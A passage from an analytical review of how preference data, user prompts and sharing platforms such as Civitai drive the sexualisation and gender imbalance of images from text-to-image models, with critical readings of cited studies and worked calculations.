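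Using these scores to guide image generation made faces younger and more feminine, and sometimes overrode prompts that asked for an unattractive face. This suggests a plausible explanation for the April result, which is that people asked to judge a picture partly judge the attractiveness of the person in it, and the reward model learns to do the same. It does not replicate that result, because an image of an attractive face is not necessarily sexualised.

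### What the preference data contain

If PickScore learned to favour sexualised women from Pick-a-Pic, the dataset should show signs of it. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) drew ten samples of 1,000 comparisons and kept the picture the user had preferred, or a random one if there was a tie. An object detector listed what each picture contained. Some of the preferred pictures showed sexualised or naked women although the prompts hadn't asked for that. The researchers also found child sexual abuse material and reported it to the dataset's creators, who took the dataset offline.

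Kirstain and colleagues had tried to prevent this by blocking prompts that contained phrases from an NSFW list and banning users who generated NSFW content. But blocking phrases doesn't stop a harmless prompt from producing a sexualised image.

The audit shows that a model trained on this dataset learns from sexualised pictures, but it does not show that users preferred them to the alternatives. If both pictures in a pair were sexualised, choosing one doesn't show a preference for sexualised pictures. Users also had a reason to choose even if they disliked both, because the app required them to rank the pair before it showed a new picture for the same prompt. We still lack a figure for how often users choose the sexualised picture when the other is not sexualised, counted separately for pictures of women and men. Comparing the two matters more because the audit also found unrequested sexualisation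 of men.

In *From Preferences to Prejudice*, Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) took pairs of pictures, one of a man and one of a woman, and grouped them by activity. In HPDv2, the dataset behind one version of HPS, raters preferred the picture of the man more often for 18 of 26 activities. In Pick-a-Pic, raters preferred the picture of the woman more often for 11 of 18, which could easily be chance.

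They then retrained a video model using different reward models, so this experiment changed the model itself, not just the noise. The prompts gave an ethnicity and an activity but no gender. The shares below are calculated from the paper's average gender scores.

| Video model | Women among the people shown |
|---|---|
| Before preference training | 10% |
| Trained with HPSv2.0 | 4% |
| Trained with PickScore | 31% |
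| Trained with HPSv2.1 | 39% |
| Trained with a reward model that always favours men | 2% |
| Trained with a reward model that always favours women | 35% |

The last two rows are the strongest evidence that preference data can cause a change, because Cai and colleagues built both reward models from the same pictures and reversed only which gender was preferred. The PickScore row shows that a small difference in scores can have a large effect, since PickScore rated women only about a tenth of a standard deviation higher than men. It also shows that preference training can reduce the male default. A model could therefore improve on representation while getting worse on sexualisation, but the study didn't measure how the women looked.

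### How much reaches an ordinary picture

Abdel Magid and colleagues used small, fast models that draw a picture in one step, and they left full fine-tuning to others. Their method pushes each picture hard towards a high score. Fine-tuning usually includes a brake. As Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility*, write the standard objective, the developer maximises

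average score − β × distance from the original model

where a larger β keeps the new model closer to the old one. In the ideal case, each picture's new probability is proportional to its old probability × e^(score ÷ β). Suppose 5% of a model's pictures of women are revealing, and their higher scores double their odds. After fine-tuning, the share is about 9.5%. If a service instead generates ten pictures and shows the one with the highest score, and revealing pictures always score highest, users see one 40% of the time. The same reward model can have a mild or a drastic effect depending on how hard the developer relies on it.

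Li and colleagues fine-tuned the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 on Pick-a-Pic, using a method that learns from likes and dislikes of individual pictures. Judges preferred the fine-tuned model's pictures to the original model's 75% of the time, and to those of a version tuned with DPO 69% of the time.

Those win rates don't show whether images of women became more sexualised, because the judges only said which picture they preferred. The researchers also took the judges' prompts from another dataset because they found some Pick-a-Pic prompts suggestive, and they warn that the choices in Pick-a-Pic may favour inappropriate images. Measuring the NSFW rate before and after such fine-tuning, with prompts that differ only in gender, would show whether it changes the gap between images of women and men.

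Tuning can also make pictures less sexual. *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) used an NSFW classifier as the reward. Given the word "swimsuit", the model mostly drew people wearing one before tuning and the garment lying flat afterwards.

### Other people's choices

Preference training makes it harder to separate what users want from what the model does. If a neutral prompt produces a sexualised image of a woman, an audit would count the image as the model's default because the user didn't ask for it to be sexualised. But that default may partly come from choices other users made years earlier, when they could choose only between pictures that earlier models had produced.

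Developers also influence the results when they choose whom to recruit, what to ask and which comparisons to remove. The experiment by Mannering and colleagues shows that the wording of the question alone can change the rankings. Taylor and colleagues traced the history of the LAION-Aesthetics predictor and found that the ratings used to train it came mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. Likes on sharing platforms could supply the same kind of training data from a different group of people.

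Once a dataset becomes a standard, the choices of the people who contributed to it can affect new models for years. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) acknowledges that the second version of Pick-a-Pic contains NSFW prompts, but still trains on it so that the results are comparable with earlier methods. It recommends filtering out such content in future. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) trains on the first version of Pick-a-Pic, three years after its release.

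Later users can't always opt out by writing a clearer prompt. *Position* (2025), a paper on aesthetic tuning, reports that tuned models produce conventionally beautiful pictures even when the prompt explicitly asks for something else. One alternative to averaging everyone's choices is to learn a separate reward for each user, as *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) does for the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most comparisons. Someone who likes revealing pictures could then get more of them without changing what others see, but a user with no history would still need a default.

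## What do users ask for, and how much of the result does that explain?

Unlike preference data, which record the pictures people chose, prompts record what they asked for. In a large public collection of Stable Diffusion prompts from 2022, people named women about twice as often as men, and words like "beautiful" and "sexy" were more typical of prompts for women. The models may therefore be giving users what they want, but prompts are only indirect evidence of that because people adapt them to a particular model. They leave out what the model does anyway, copy wording from one another and add terms that seem to improve the picture.

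### Two requests for women to every one for men

Asadchy and Schich (2024), in *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men*, analysed the prompts in *DiffusionDB*, which came from 10,380 people using Stable Diffusion on its public Discord server in August 2022. They treated a prompt as a request for a man if it contained "male", "man", "boy" or "guy", and as a request for a woman if it contained "female", "woman", "girl" or "gal". They dropped prompts with words from both lists. Of the remaining requests, 67.8% were for women and 32.2% for men.

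Asadchy and Schich's figure of over 1.8 million prompts depicting men and women is the size of the whole collection, which also includes prompts for other subjects, such as cats and landscapes. In *A Prompt Log Analysis of Text-to-Image Generation Systems*, Xie, Pan and colleagues (2023) counted the same 10,380 users and about 1.8 million different prompts without selecting by gender. The gendered prompts produced about 2.4 million of the collection's 14 million pictures, or 17%.

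Many of the other pictures also show people. A prompt for a queen, a wizard or a politician may contain none of the eight words. According to *DiffusionDB*, users generated over 65,000 pictures with "Donald Trump" in the prompt and over 48,000 with "Joe Biden", and they also often named female celebrities. The two-to-one ratio therefore covers only people whom users described by gender. The ratio among all the people they asked for could be higher or lower.

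The word lists also match some names by accident. Because "gal" and "guy" are on the lists, any prompt that names the actress Gal Gadot counts as a request for a woman, and a prompt for a landscape in the style of the painter Guy Denning counts as a request for a man. This affects Asadchy and Schich's finding that Gadot is typical of prompts for women and Denning of prompts for men.

### What sets the descriptions apart

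The median prompt for women was longer than the median prompt for men. Asadchy and Schich give the median for all prompts, 23 words, but not the two separate medians, so the size of the difference is unclear. They also don't report what the extra words were for, which could be describing a body or naming an artist and a type of lighting. Users had some reason to write more about any subject they cared about, because Xie and colleagues found, in a separate set of rated pictures, that longer prompts earned slightly higher ratings (a correlation of 0.197).

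To find the words that distinguish the two groups, Asadchy and Schich trained a classifier to guess whether a prompt was for a woman or a man. They first gave every word in a prompt a score, known as TF-IDF. In its usual form,

score = times the word appears in the prompt × log(number of prompts ÷ number of prompts containing the word)

so a rare word counts for more than a common one. The classifier then learned a weight for each word, positive if it pointed to a woman and negative if it pointed to a man, and added up weight × score across the prompt. They used equal numbers of both kinds of prompt, so guessing would be right half the time. They presumably removed the eight gender words first, since a classifier that saw them would hardly ever be wrong.

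The classifier was right 76% of the time when it guessed "man" and 79% of the time when it guessed "woman". "Beautiful" and "sexy" were among the strongest signs of a prompt for a woman, as were "masculine" and "bearded" for a man.

These percentages may not be final, because the manuscript still has the note "(update the numbers later)" beside them. They may also be too high. Xie and colleagues found that users on the same server wrote an average of about 14 prompts per session, typically changing around five words each time. If some versions of a prompt were in the training set and others in the test set, the classifier was tested on prompts very similar to those it was trained on. Putting all of each user's prompts in the same set would avoid this. Even if the percentages are right, the classifier got more than a fifth of prompts wrong, so many requests for women and men must be much alike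 once the gender word is removed.

A word can be a strong sign of whether a prompt is for a woman or a man and still be rare, although Asadchy and Schich sometimes describe their list as the most frequent words. Suppose, with invented figures, that "sexy" appears in 2% of prompts for women and 0.1% of prompts for men. In a set with equal numbers of each, about 95% of the prompts containing "sexy" would be for women, but 98% of the prompts for women wouldn't contain it. Asadchy and Schich give no percentages of this kind, so we can't tell from their results how often people ask for sexualised women.

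They also sorted the strongest words into themes by hand, after reading some of the prompts for context. They conclude that users describe men in terms of dominance and women in terms of "body and submission". The words for women are mostly about looks, such as "pretty", "gorgeous", "lips" and "bikini". But none of the listed words means submission, and "goddess" and "giantess" suggest the opposite. Many of the words for men are also about looks, such as "handsome", "beard", "jaw" and "bald".

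Several words may be parts of fixed phrases. Asadchy and Schich list "iron" and "burning" under strength, but these could come from the superhero Iron Man and the Burning Man festival. "Pearl", which they list under women's appearance, could come from the painting *Girl with a Pearl Earring*. They report no check by independent raters. Counting pairs of neighbouring words would show how many of the themes remain once these phrases are accounted for.

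### Naming a woman and wanting one

The two-to-one ratio could arise even if users wanted equal numbers of women and men, because the models' male default gives people more reason to name a woman than a man. Let d be the share of the people users want to see who are women. Let f be how often users state the gender when they want a woman, and m how often they do so when they want a man. Then

women's share of gendered prompts = d × f ÷ (d × f + (1 − d) × m)

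If d is 50%, users need to state the gender only 2.1 times as often for women as for men to produce the 67.8% in the Discord prompts. A difference about that large appears in the captions for mechanics that Seshadri and colleagues examined, where writers named the gender of 68% of the women and 30% of the men. With those rates, the formula gives 69%. Mechanics are mostly men and captions are not prompts, so this doesn't establish that demand is equal, but the 67.8% figure alone can't rule it out.

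"Engineer", "witch" and "princess" were among the words associated with women, while no profession was associated with men. Asadchy and Schich suggest that prompts for men may concentrate on the face. Alternatively, people who want a male engineer may just type "engineer", so their prompts never enter the sample.

Users' edits to their prompts can help test this. Xie and colleagues looked for consecutive prompts in which a user changed exactly one word. On Stable Diffusion, the most common swap was "man" to "woman", with 216 cases, followed by "woman" to "man", with 187. Including swaps between "male" and "female", the totals are 313 towards women and 294 towards men. Xie and colleagues think users make these swaps to try out alternatives, and the near balance supports that reading. However, the swaps start from prompts that already name a gender. Cases where someone typed "a pilot", got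 a man, and then tried "a female pilot" are more useful, and counting them in the same logs would show how often people name women to correct the default.

The male default can't explain the adjectives, because nobody needs to write "sexy" to get a woman instead of a man. "Beautiful" is less clear, because people also use it to improve pictures in general, whatever they show. It appears in about 8% of the prompts in the set of rated pictures. But if people used it only to improve pictures in general, it would be about as common in prompts for men as in prompts for women, and it would not help the classifier. So some of its use probably reflects how people want women to look.

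### Borrowed words

Users also change their wording when the models change. In *No Longer Trending on Artstation*, McCormack, Llano and colleagues (2024) compared the Discord prompts with two sets from Midjourney, one from 2022 and one from late 2023. They report over three million prompts in total, though their figures after cleaning add up to 2.6 million. The terms "artstation" and "trending on artstation", which refer to a site where artists show their work, were among the ten most common in both 2022 sets, but not in the late 2023 set.

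McCormack and colleagues think this happened because early guides to Stable Diffusion recommended the terms and newer models no longer needed them. Someone who read the 2022 prompts as a list of what users wanted would have wrongly concluded that huge numbers of people were interested in that website.

*Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation* (De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic, 2025) reports an even faster change on CivitAI. In January 2024, a new family of models appeared whose developers had tagged the training pictures with quality scores and content ratings. In February, 39.58% of prompts contained such tags, which users had not written in the months before. Users may paste in a string of tags to get either a sharper picture or an explicit one, so it takes some care to tell the two requests apart.

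The same study measured how often people repeat prompts, using 5.9 million prompts from October 2023 to April 2024, of which 2.7 million were distinct. The monthly counts imply that exact repeats rose from 40% of submissions in October to 57% in March and 55% in April, although De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic describe the share as a steady 40–50%.

Of 2.5 million distinct prompts, 66.8% were close variants of another prompt. The three largest groups of variants made up about one in seven of the total, and the prompts in all three were for a single female figure, combining terms for picture quality with details of her appearance. One group contained 34,786 prompts from 928 people, an average of about 37 each.

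How much repetition weakens the evidence of demand is debatable. Someone who submits 37 versions of one description presumably likes the results, and a newcomer who copies a popular prompt still chose it over others. But the newcomer may have chosen it for the lighting, and got the woman and her figure only because the prompt included them. Counting people instead of prompts would at least prevent a few hundred users from being mistaken for tens of thousands. The problem also affects the Discord prompts, where the median user wrote 62 prompts and one wrote 19,556.

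Copying a whole prompt from someone else was rare on Discord. Xie and colleagues found that only 0.94% of distinct prompts came from more than one user. But they counted only exact matches, so they would miss anyone who copied a prompt and changed a single word.

De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic also found that both prompts and pictures became less varied after February 2024, which they take as evidence that users' repetitive prompts shape the output beyond the models' own biases. This is hard to establish because the new models had just arrived and could have made pictures more alike whatever people typed. Running the October prompts on the new models, and the April prompts on an older one, would separate the two effects.

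Many image generators let users add a negative prompt, a second text that lists what the picture should avoid. De Rosa Palmini, Wagner and Cetinic (2024) found in *Civiverse* that "ugly" was the eighth most common term in negative prompts on CivitAI, among terms for watermarks, blur and badly drawn hands. People probably paste in such lists to prevent technical faults, but "ugly" may also push faces towards conventional good looks. If so, a researcher who reads only the main prompts would wrongly attribute to the model an effect that came from the user's negative prompt.

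### Which users, on which service

The Discord users were trying Stable Diffusion before its public release, and *DiffusionDB* warns that they were probably AI art enthusiasts whose prompts may differ from a beginner's. Nobody recorded their gender, so Asadchy and Schich could not check whether women and men ask for different things.

The server also banned sexual content, and an automatic filter blurred pictures that got past the ban. Both would discourage people from requesting sexual pictures, so the prompts probably understate interest in them. An automatic detector is little help in counting the requests that remain, because only 36% of the prompts it flagged were NSFW.

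CivitAI has the opposite problem because it allows sexual content. More than half the pictures in the *Civiverse* data are rated above PG-13, and the data include only pictures that people chose to post. *Patterns of Creativity* (2024) uses both collections and draws the same contrast between a strictly moderated service and a more open one. Neither collection is a fair sample of everyone who uses image models, nor would an average of the two be.

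The design of a service also affects how many different prompts its users write. *The role of interface design on prompt-mediated creativity in Generative AI* (Torricelli, Martino and colleagues, 2023) compared 992 users of Pick-a-Pic, the app behind the PickScore data, with Discord users who had submitted similar numbers of requests. Pick-a-Pic users could get another picture for the same prompt with one click. They wrote 8.7 different prompts on average, compared with 58.0 for the Discord users, and their prompts were shorter.

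People came to the two services for different purposes, so the button may not explain the whole difference. But a researcher who counts distinct prompts would give a Discord user almost seven times the weight of an equally active Pick-a-Pic user.

The pictures that Midjourney users chose to enlarge give some evidence of which pictures people liked. McCormack and colleagues used a captioning program to describe 536,014 of these pictures. The captions mentioned a woman for 22.26% of the pictures and a man for 16.2%, so women made up 58% of these mentions. Women's lead is smaller here than in the Discord prompts, though the two figures come from different services and measure different things.

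McCormack and colleagues also write that most of the images are close-ups or medium shots of young women, which is hard to reconcile with the 22% figure. Even so, the enlarged pictures show more women than men, while models tested with neutral prompts mostly produce men. Users and models seem to push the gender balance in opposite directions, so a gallery can be full of women even if its model rarely produces them unless asked.

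*Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026) analyses 20,840 newer prompts from a working image service, but its purpose is to find out where models fail. The requests were varied and changed quickly, and many needed knowledge that a model may lack, such as what the mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo looks like. Given that variety, people may not still write prompts the way Discord users did in 2022.

*Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (2026) examines about 1.4 million Midjourney prompts, filtered from 2.5 million in a clean-up that ended by removing near-duplicates. Sorting these prompts by gender word would usefully update the two-to-one ratio, but removing near-duplicates lowers the women's share if people repeat their prompts for women more than their prompts for men.

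### Dividing a gap between users and model

Even with perfect records of what users asked for and what they got, researchers could not always say how much of a difference between women and men comes from the prompts and how much from the model.

In an invented example, users ask for sexualised content in 30% of prompts for women and 10% of prompts for men. When users ask for it, the model supplies it 90% of the time for both. When they don't ask, the model supplies it anyway in 10% of pictures of women and 2% of pictures of men. The totals are

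women: 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.10 = 34%

men: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%

so the gap is 23.2 percentage points.

One way to divide the gap between women and men is to equalise the prompts first. If users asked for sexualised women only 10% of the time, as they do for men, the women's total would fall from 34% to 18%. This attributes 16 points of the gap to the prompts and the remaining 7.2 to the model. The other way is to equalise the model first. If it sexualised only 2% of women when not asked to, as it does for men, the women's total would fall from 34% to 28.4%. This attributes 5.6 points to the model and the remaining 17.6 to the prompts.

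| Invented example | Model's default for women | Model's default for men |
|---|---|---|
| Requests as frequent as for women | 34% | 28.4% |
| Requests as frequent as for men | 18% | 10.8% |

Both calculations go from the top left of the table to the bottom right. The first goes down and then across, and the second across and then down.

The results differ because the model's default matters only when the user hasn't asked. If users ask less often, the default decides more of the pictures, so a biased default does more damage. The difference between the two results, 1.6 points, is the 20-point gap in requests multiplied by the 8-point gap in defaults. Those points depend on both gaps, so there is no better reason to assign them to the prompts than to the model. Averaging the two results splits them equally, giving 16.8 points for the prompts and 6.4 for the model. This is a reasonable convention,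 but there is no single correct split.

In this example the prompts account for most of the gap whichever is equalised first, but with other figures the result can depend on the order. Suppose the model sexualises 25% of women without being asked, with everything else unchanged. The gap is then 33.7 points. Equalising the prompts first attributes 13 points to the prompts and 20.7 to the model, while equalising the model first attributes 17.6 to the prompts and 16.1 to the model. Two analysts using the same data could therefore disagree about whether users or the model contributed more, without either making a mistake.

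Analysts would also have to agree on what counts as a request. Asadchy and Schich found that "warframe", the name of a science-fiction game, was associated with prompts for images of women, and they note that the game's female figures often have hourglass shapes and tight armour. Someone who types the name may want that look or may just like the game. If analysts count the word as a request, they attribute a sexualised picture to the user. If they don't, they count the picture towards the rate at which the model produces sexualised images by default.

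Researchers could measure all four cells of the table by collecting real prompts for women and for men, generating pictures from each prompt as written and again with the gender word swapped, and having people rate the results. Some swaps would produce strange requests, such as a bearded princess, and the researchers would have to report how many of these they left out. Repeating the test on a second model would also be worthwhile, because people wrote the prompts with the first one in mind.

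## How do sharing platforms shape what is made?

Users of a sharing platform can influence what others make. They see and like each other's pictures, copy the prompts and download the models behind them, and the site's design affects which pictures and models they come across first. Most of the evidence concerns Civitai, the largest site for sharing image models and their output. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, report that it had about 3 million registered users and 12 to 13 million monthly visitors in November 2024.

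Most of the people in images on Civitai are women, and most of the images have an adult rating. It is harder to show that the site's design caused this, because a site that allows sexual content also attracts people who want to make it.

### Two years of posted pictures

Wagner and Cetinic collected the public records of 40.6 million images and 231,252 models posted by the end of 2024 (preprint 2025, published in *Big Data & Society* in 2026). They counted everything the site rated above PG (PG-13, R, X or XXX) as NSFW. By that measure, the NSFW share rose from 41% in January 2023 to 80% in December 2024.

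| Month | Images posted | NSFW share |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 26,789 | 41% |
| February 2023 | 65,916 | 51% |
| August 2023 | 334,493 | 45% |
| January 2024 | 817,261 | 59% |
| April 2024 | 1,854,660 | 73% |
| June 2024 | 2,968,333 | 79% |
| December 2024 | 5,539,773 | 80% |

PG-13 covers violence and light gore as well as revealing clothing, so 80% is not the share of sexual images, let alone explicit ones. *Patterns of Creativity* gives almost the same figures for images "above PG-13" (55.19% in October 2023 and 72.94% in April 2024, against 55.4% and 72.9%). The match suggests that it also counted PG-13 images, and that the share above PG-13 was lower than it reports.

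The share stayed near 50% for most of 2023, climbed steeply in the first half of 2024 and then levelled off. PG images also increased during 2024. Their monthly number more than tripled between January and December, while the monthly number of NSFW images grew ninefold.

Wagner and Cetinic ran an automatic age and gender classifier on a 0.1% sample (40,636 images). It found 6.24 female figures for each male one. Of the images of women, 85.4% were rated NSFW, compared with 73.7% of the images of men. The classifier estimated the women's average age at 24 and the men's at 31.

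The 6.24 figure is an unweighted average of 24 monthly ratios, so about two dozen images from January 2023 count as much as several thousand from December 2024. Pooling the monthly figures gives a ratio of about six to one, with NSFW rates of roughly 82% for women and 68% for men.

The share of images rated NSFW rose from about 65% in 2023 to about 85% in the second half of 2024 for images of women, and from about 37% to about 74% for images of men. The gap shrank from 28 points to 11, while the ratio of images of women to images of men stayed close to six to one. These figures may overstate the gap in sexual content, because Civitai rates images partly with automatic classifiers, which tend to flag harmless pictures of women. They may also understate it, because some images of men may be rated NSFW for violence.

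At these rates, about 88% of the NSFW images of people show women. The share would still be 86% if images of women and men were equally likely to be NSFW, so it is high mainly because most of the site's images of people show women.

### Tags, likes, money and rankings

People tag the models they upload to Civitai, and visitors use the tags to find models. "Woman" appears on 29.2% of models, "girls" on 15.7% and "female" on 11.2%. Of the models tagged "woman", 21% are also tagged "sexy", compared with 1.3% of those tagged "man". Even adapters for an artistic style are often tagged "female". Wagner and Cetinic suspect that creators add popular tags so that their models are easier to find, which makes those tags even more popular. That is plausible, but Civitai doesn't disclose how tags affect a model's visibility, and nobody has tested whether adding a popular tag increases downloads.

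*Patterns of Creativity* provides some direct evidence about likes. It used about 200,000 Civitai images to predict an image's likes from its prompt. Terms for a feminine subject added about 4.4 likes, more than any other feature the paper lists. Unusual angles added 3.7, fantasy elements 3.3, flattering adjectives 3.2 and details of breasts 2.8.

These figures need checking. The analysis reports that prompts explain 83% of the variation in likes, which is surprisingly high for a model that leaves out the poster's follower count and how long the image has been online. Its p-values also don't match its standard errors. The ranking of the features may still be right, and it agrees with earlier research cited by Wagner and Cetinic, which found that NSFW images on Civitai get more engagement than others.

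Civitai also has a virtual currency called Buzz, which costs about a dollar per thousand. Users spend it on generating images, tipping creators and rewarding people who fulfil their requests. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2025) found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity", which had together earned almost 1.5 million Buzz in tips, or roughly $1,500. This is about four cents per model.

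Creators may earn more elsewhere. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied 23,947 models on eight sharing sites, all advertising something that at least one of the sites prohibits or restricts, mostly sexual content or copyrighted characters. The models' descriptions contained 1,393 different links to outside pages, 43% of them to sites where creators charge for access. One group of 668 models advertised a service that makes models to order and listed 914 completed commissions. For such sellers, a free model on Civitai works as an advertisement, and downloads and likes are worth more than the tips.

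Paid requests, which Civitai calls bounties, give a better view of demand. A user offers Buzz for something they want, and others compete to supply it. Ghosh and colleagues collected 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025. About 48% were for adult content, and the weekly share had passed half by September 2024. They counted a bounty as adult only if it was rated R or above or its text asked for adult content, so PG-13 pictures don't explain the rise.

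The adult bounties paid $6.00 on average and other bounties $5.30, a small difference given that rewards in both groups typically varied by about $10. Requesters seem to have wanted more adult content over time without paying much extra for it. These amounts are minimums because some requesters arranged further payments in the comments.

Since February 2025, creators on Civitai have needed a sufficient "Creator Score", which depends on their engagement and activity, to join the site's earnings programme (Civitai, 2025). If pictures of women attract more likes, this requirement rewards people for making them. But it took effect after Wagner and Cetinic's data end, so it can't have caused the rise to 80%.

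Civitai also had a leaderboard for people who made models of celebrities. Wagner and Cetinic argue that it encouraged such models, including ones of YouTubers and Instagram users who were hardly public figures. According to Hawkins and colleagues, 2,804 people had uploaded a "Celebrity" model. About half of them had uploaded only one, while one person had uploaded 975. A leaderboard could motivate someone to upload that many, but so could an ordinary collecting hobby.

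### What people download

Model downloads matter more than likes for what people go on to make. A popular picture may inspire imitations, but people who download a model can use it to make any number of new pictures on their own computers.

Wagner and Cetinic see a strong presence of pornographic themes in their list of the 30 most downloaded adapters. At least six are for nudity or sex, judging by their names and tags, and one of these, with 363,060 downloads, refers to making dressed people appear naked. But 14 of the 30 are technical aids that sharpen detail or prevent badly drawn hands, and people may use those to make any kind of image.

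Complete models, or checkpoints, are more revealing because they determine what appears when the user adds no detail. Wagner and Cetinic gave each of the ten most downloaded checkpoints the one-word prompts "woman" and "man", with the same settings and starting noise. The women were mostly nude, while many of the men wore professional clothes. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, the models from which most of the ten derive, also differed between women and men, but less so.

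The prompts in this test did not ask for nudity, so it must have come from the checkpoints' own defaults. Someone who downloads a popular checkpoint for its realistic skin or lighting may get those defaults too. The test is small, though, with one picture per word from each checkpoint. The ten results are also not fully independent, because related models that start from the same noise tend to produce similar pictures. A few hundred pictures per checkpoint would allow an estimate of how often nudity appears, and longer prompts would show whether it persists when the user specifies a setting or clothing, such as a desk or a coat.

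### Captions from an anime image board

Some of the sexual vocabulary on Civitai comes from the programs that people use to caption pictures for training adapters. Writing captions by hand is slow, so many people use a program instead. One common program, CLIP Interrogator, writes descriptive sentences and has no explicit sexual terms in its word lists. Another common kind is trained on Danbooru, an image board for anime art, and writes short tags for details such as the number of figures, their hair and their clothes. Danbooru's members have developed a detailed vocabulary for sexual content and a much smaller one for subjects such as nature or art history.

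Training files often record their captions. Wagner and Cetinic examined the 40,000 most downloaded models and could identify the captioning program for about 11,000 of them. More than 70% of the adapters matched the image board's vocabulary, and 14% matched CLIP Interrogator. The board's tags had spread well beyond anime, since 42.6% of the models that represented real people included some.

About half of the models with readable captions had at least one tag from the board's "sex" category. About 5.6% had terms that usually refer to sexualised depictions of minors, and 2.1% had the word "rape". An adapter with hundreds of captions can easily include one such tag, and the models without readable captions may be different. Still, the vocabulary reaches users, because 77% of the models Wang and colleagues studied list words that activate them. The most common of these words, listed on 3,020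 models, was the tag for a single female figure.

Wagner and Cetinic conclude that the captioning programs help to normalise sexualised depictions. The programs make such content easier to request, because an adapter that has learned a tag can produce what it describes when a user types it. Their effect on images that nobody asked to be sexual is less clear, and they could even make those images less sexualised.

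Naming a feature in a caption can keep it from becoming associated with the plainer word, as with captions that say "female engineer". An adapter can learn to connect nudity with the tag "nude" if a captioning program applies that tag to every nude picture. But if the program has no sexual terms and describes the same picture as "a woman in a room", the adapter has to connect the nudity with "woman". Nobody seems to have tested this by training an adapter twice on the same pictures, once with each kind of caption, and comparing how much the two versions sexualise women when the prompt is plain.

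### Does the site reinforce its own habits?

Wagner and Cetinic describe the rise in NSFW content as consistent with a self-reinforcing process. Adult pictures attract likes, creators respond by making more of them and training models on similar material, and those models make adult pictures more common by default. There is evidence for parts of this. Pictures of women do seem to get more likes, and the popular checkpoints do undress women in the images they generate. But evidence that creators change what they make in response to likes is missing.

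A change in who uses the site could produce the same rise. In a hypothetical example, 30% of one group's images and 90% of another's are NSFW. If the second group's share of all images grows from 18% to 83%, the site's NSFW share rises from 41% to 80%, even though neither group has changed its habits. The number of images posted each month grew about 200-fold over the two years, so newcomers must have made most of the later images. Many of them may have come because other services refuse sexual requests.

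New tools are another possible explanation for the rise. The steepest part, from 61% in February 2024 to 76% in May, followed the arrival in January of the models that respond to content-rating tags, which gave users a simple way to ask for explicit pictures. Civitai may also have changed how it rates images, since it uses several classifiers along with manual review and doesn't say which versions it used when.

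The steady ratio of women to men is weak evidence against the strongest version of the theory. If likes for pictures of women kept leading creators to make more of them, the ratio should have grown, but it has been about six to one since mid-2023. It may already have reached a ceiling by then. Tracking individual accounts would be a better test, because it would show whether people post more adult pictures after one of theirs does well.

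*Patterns of Creativity* grouped prompts from Civitai and from the Stable Diffusion Discord server, which has stricter rules, into topics. Sexual topics were prominent on Civitai, while artists and painting styles were prominent on the Discord server. This is only weak evidence that the rules made the difference, because the two sets of prompts also come from different years, users and models.

### Models of real people

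Wagner and Cetinic found 33,804 adapters, about 15% of the total, that Civitai marked as imitating a real person. After removing duplicates and uncertain cases, they could identify 8,243 individuals. Actors were the largest group for both women and men, followed by adult performers for women and public figures for men. The method depends on language models recognising a name, so it almost inevitably misses private people.

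The 34,439 "Celebrity" models that Hawkins and colleagues counted are probably largely the same ones. People had downloaded them almost 15 million times by the end of 2024. Hawkins and colleagues then manually reviewed a smaller set of models from Civitai and Hugging Face, a general site for sharing AI models. Of the 2,083 that imitated a real person, 96% imitated a woman. On Civitai, models of women also received 98% of the downloads.

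Nobody can count what people make with these models at home. Civitai's rules at the time prohibited sexual pictures of real people on the site, so creators also had a reason not to advertise that use. Even so, 14.5% of the "Celebrity" models had the tag "sexy", and some creators wrote in the description that their model tended towards nudity. Over 1,000 had tags for Instagram, and one of these imitated a person with fewer than 10,000 followers.

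Hugging Face's ban on content that depicts people without their consent covered the models themselves, while Civitai's rule applied to the generated pictures.

| Share of the models examined | Civitai | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion: imitates a real person | 11% | 0.3% |
| Flux: imitates a real person | 35% | 14.5% |
| Stable Diffusion: name suggests sexual use | 3.3% | 4.6% |
| Flux: name suggests sexual use | 5.3% | 3.4% |

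Civitai and Hugging Face differ far more on real people than on sexual content, as one would expect if Hugging Face's rule about consent had an effect. But Hawkins and colleagues compared only adapters on Civitai with all kinds of models on Hugging Face, and they used a different minimum download count for each site. Even with the rule, one in seven of the Flux models on Hugging Face imitated a real person. Hawkins and colleagues think the site mostly acted when someone reported a model.

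Requests followed a similar pattern. Ghosh and colleagues found 323 bounties for pictures or models of real people, 289 for women and 31 for men. Only 24 were openly for adult content. 404 Media reported in *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* that at least one early bounty was for a private person with no significant public presence online.

Civitai displayed a notice allowing only work-safe, non-commercial use on many of these requests. It appeared on 86% of the ordinary requests but only 14 of the 24 adult ones (58%). Civitai banned bounties for real people in August 2024, but Ghosh and colleagues still found some when they wrote up their study.

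### The 2025 ban

Civitai's rule against sexual pictures of real people was hard to enforce from the start. Gorwa and Veale point out in *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) that even a company with more resources would struggle, because uploaders can hide what a model is for. Civitai could check the example pictures beside a model, but not what people made after downloading it.

The pressure that changed the rule came largely from companies that Civitai depended on. In December 2023, its cloud provider, OctoML, stopped working with it after reports of illegal sexual images, according to Engadget's *Controversial AI image platform Civitai dropped by its cloud computing provider*. In April 2025, under pressure from payment processors, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme content. It also stopped creators from earning money from content showing real people and made that content harder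 to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*.

Civitai still lost its card processor. 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported that users would be unable to buy Buzz or start memberships by card from 23 May.

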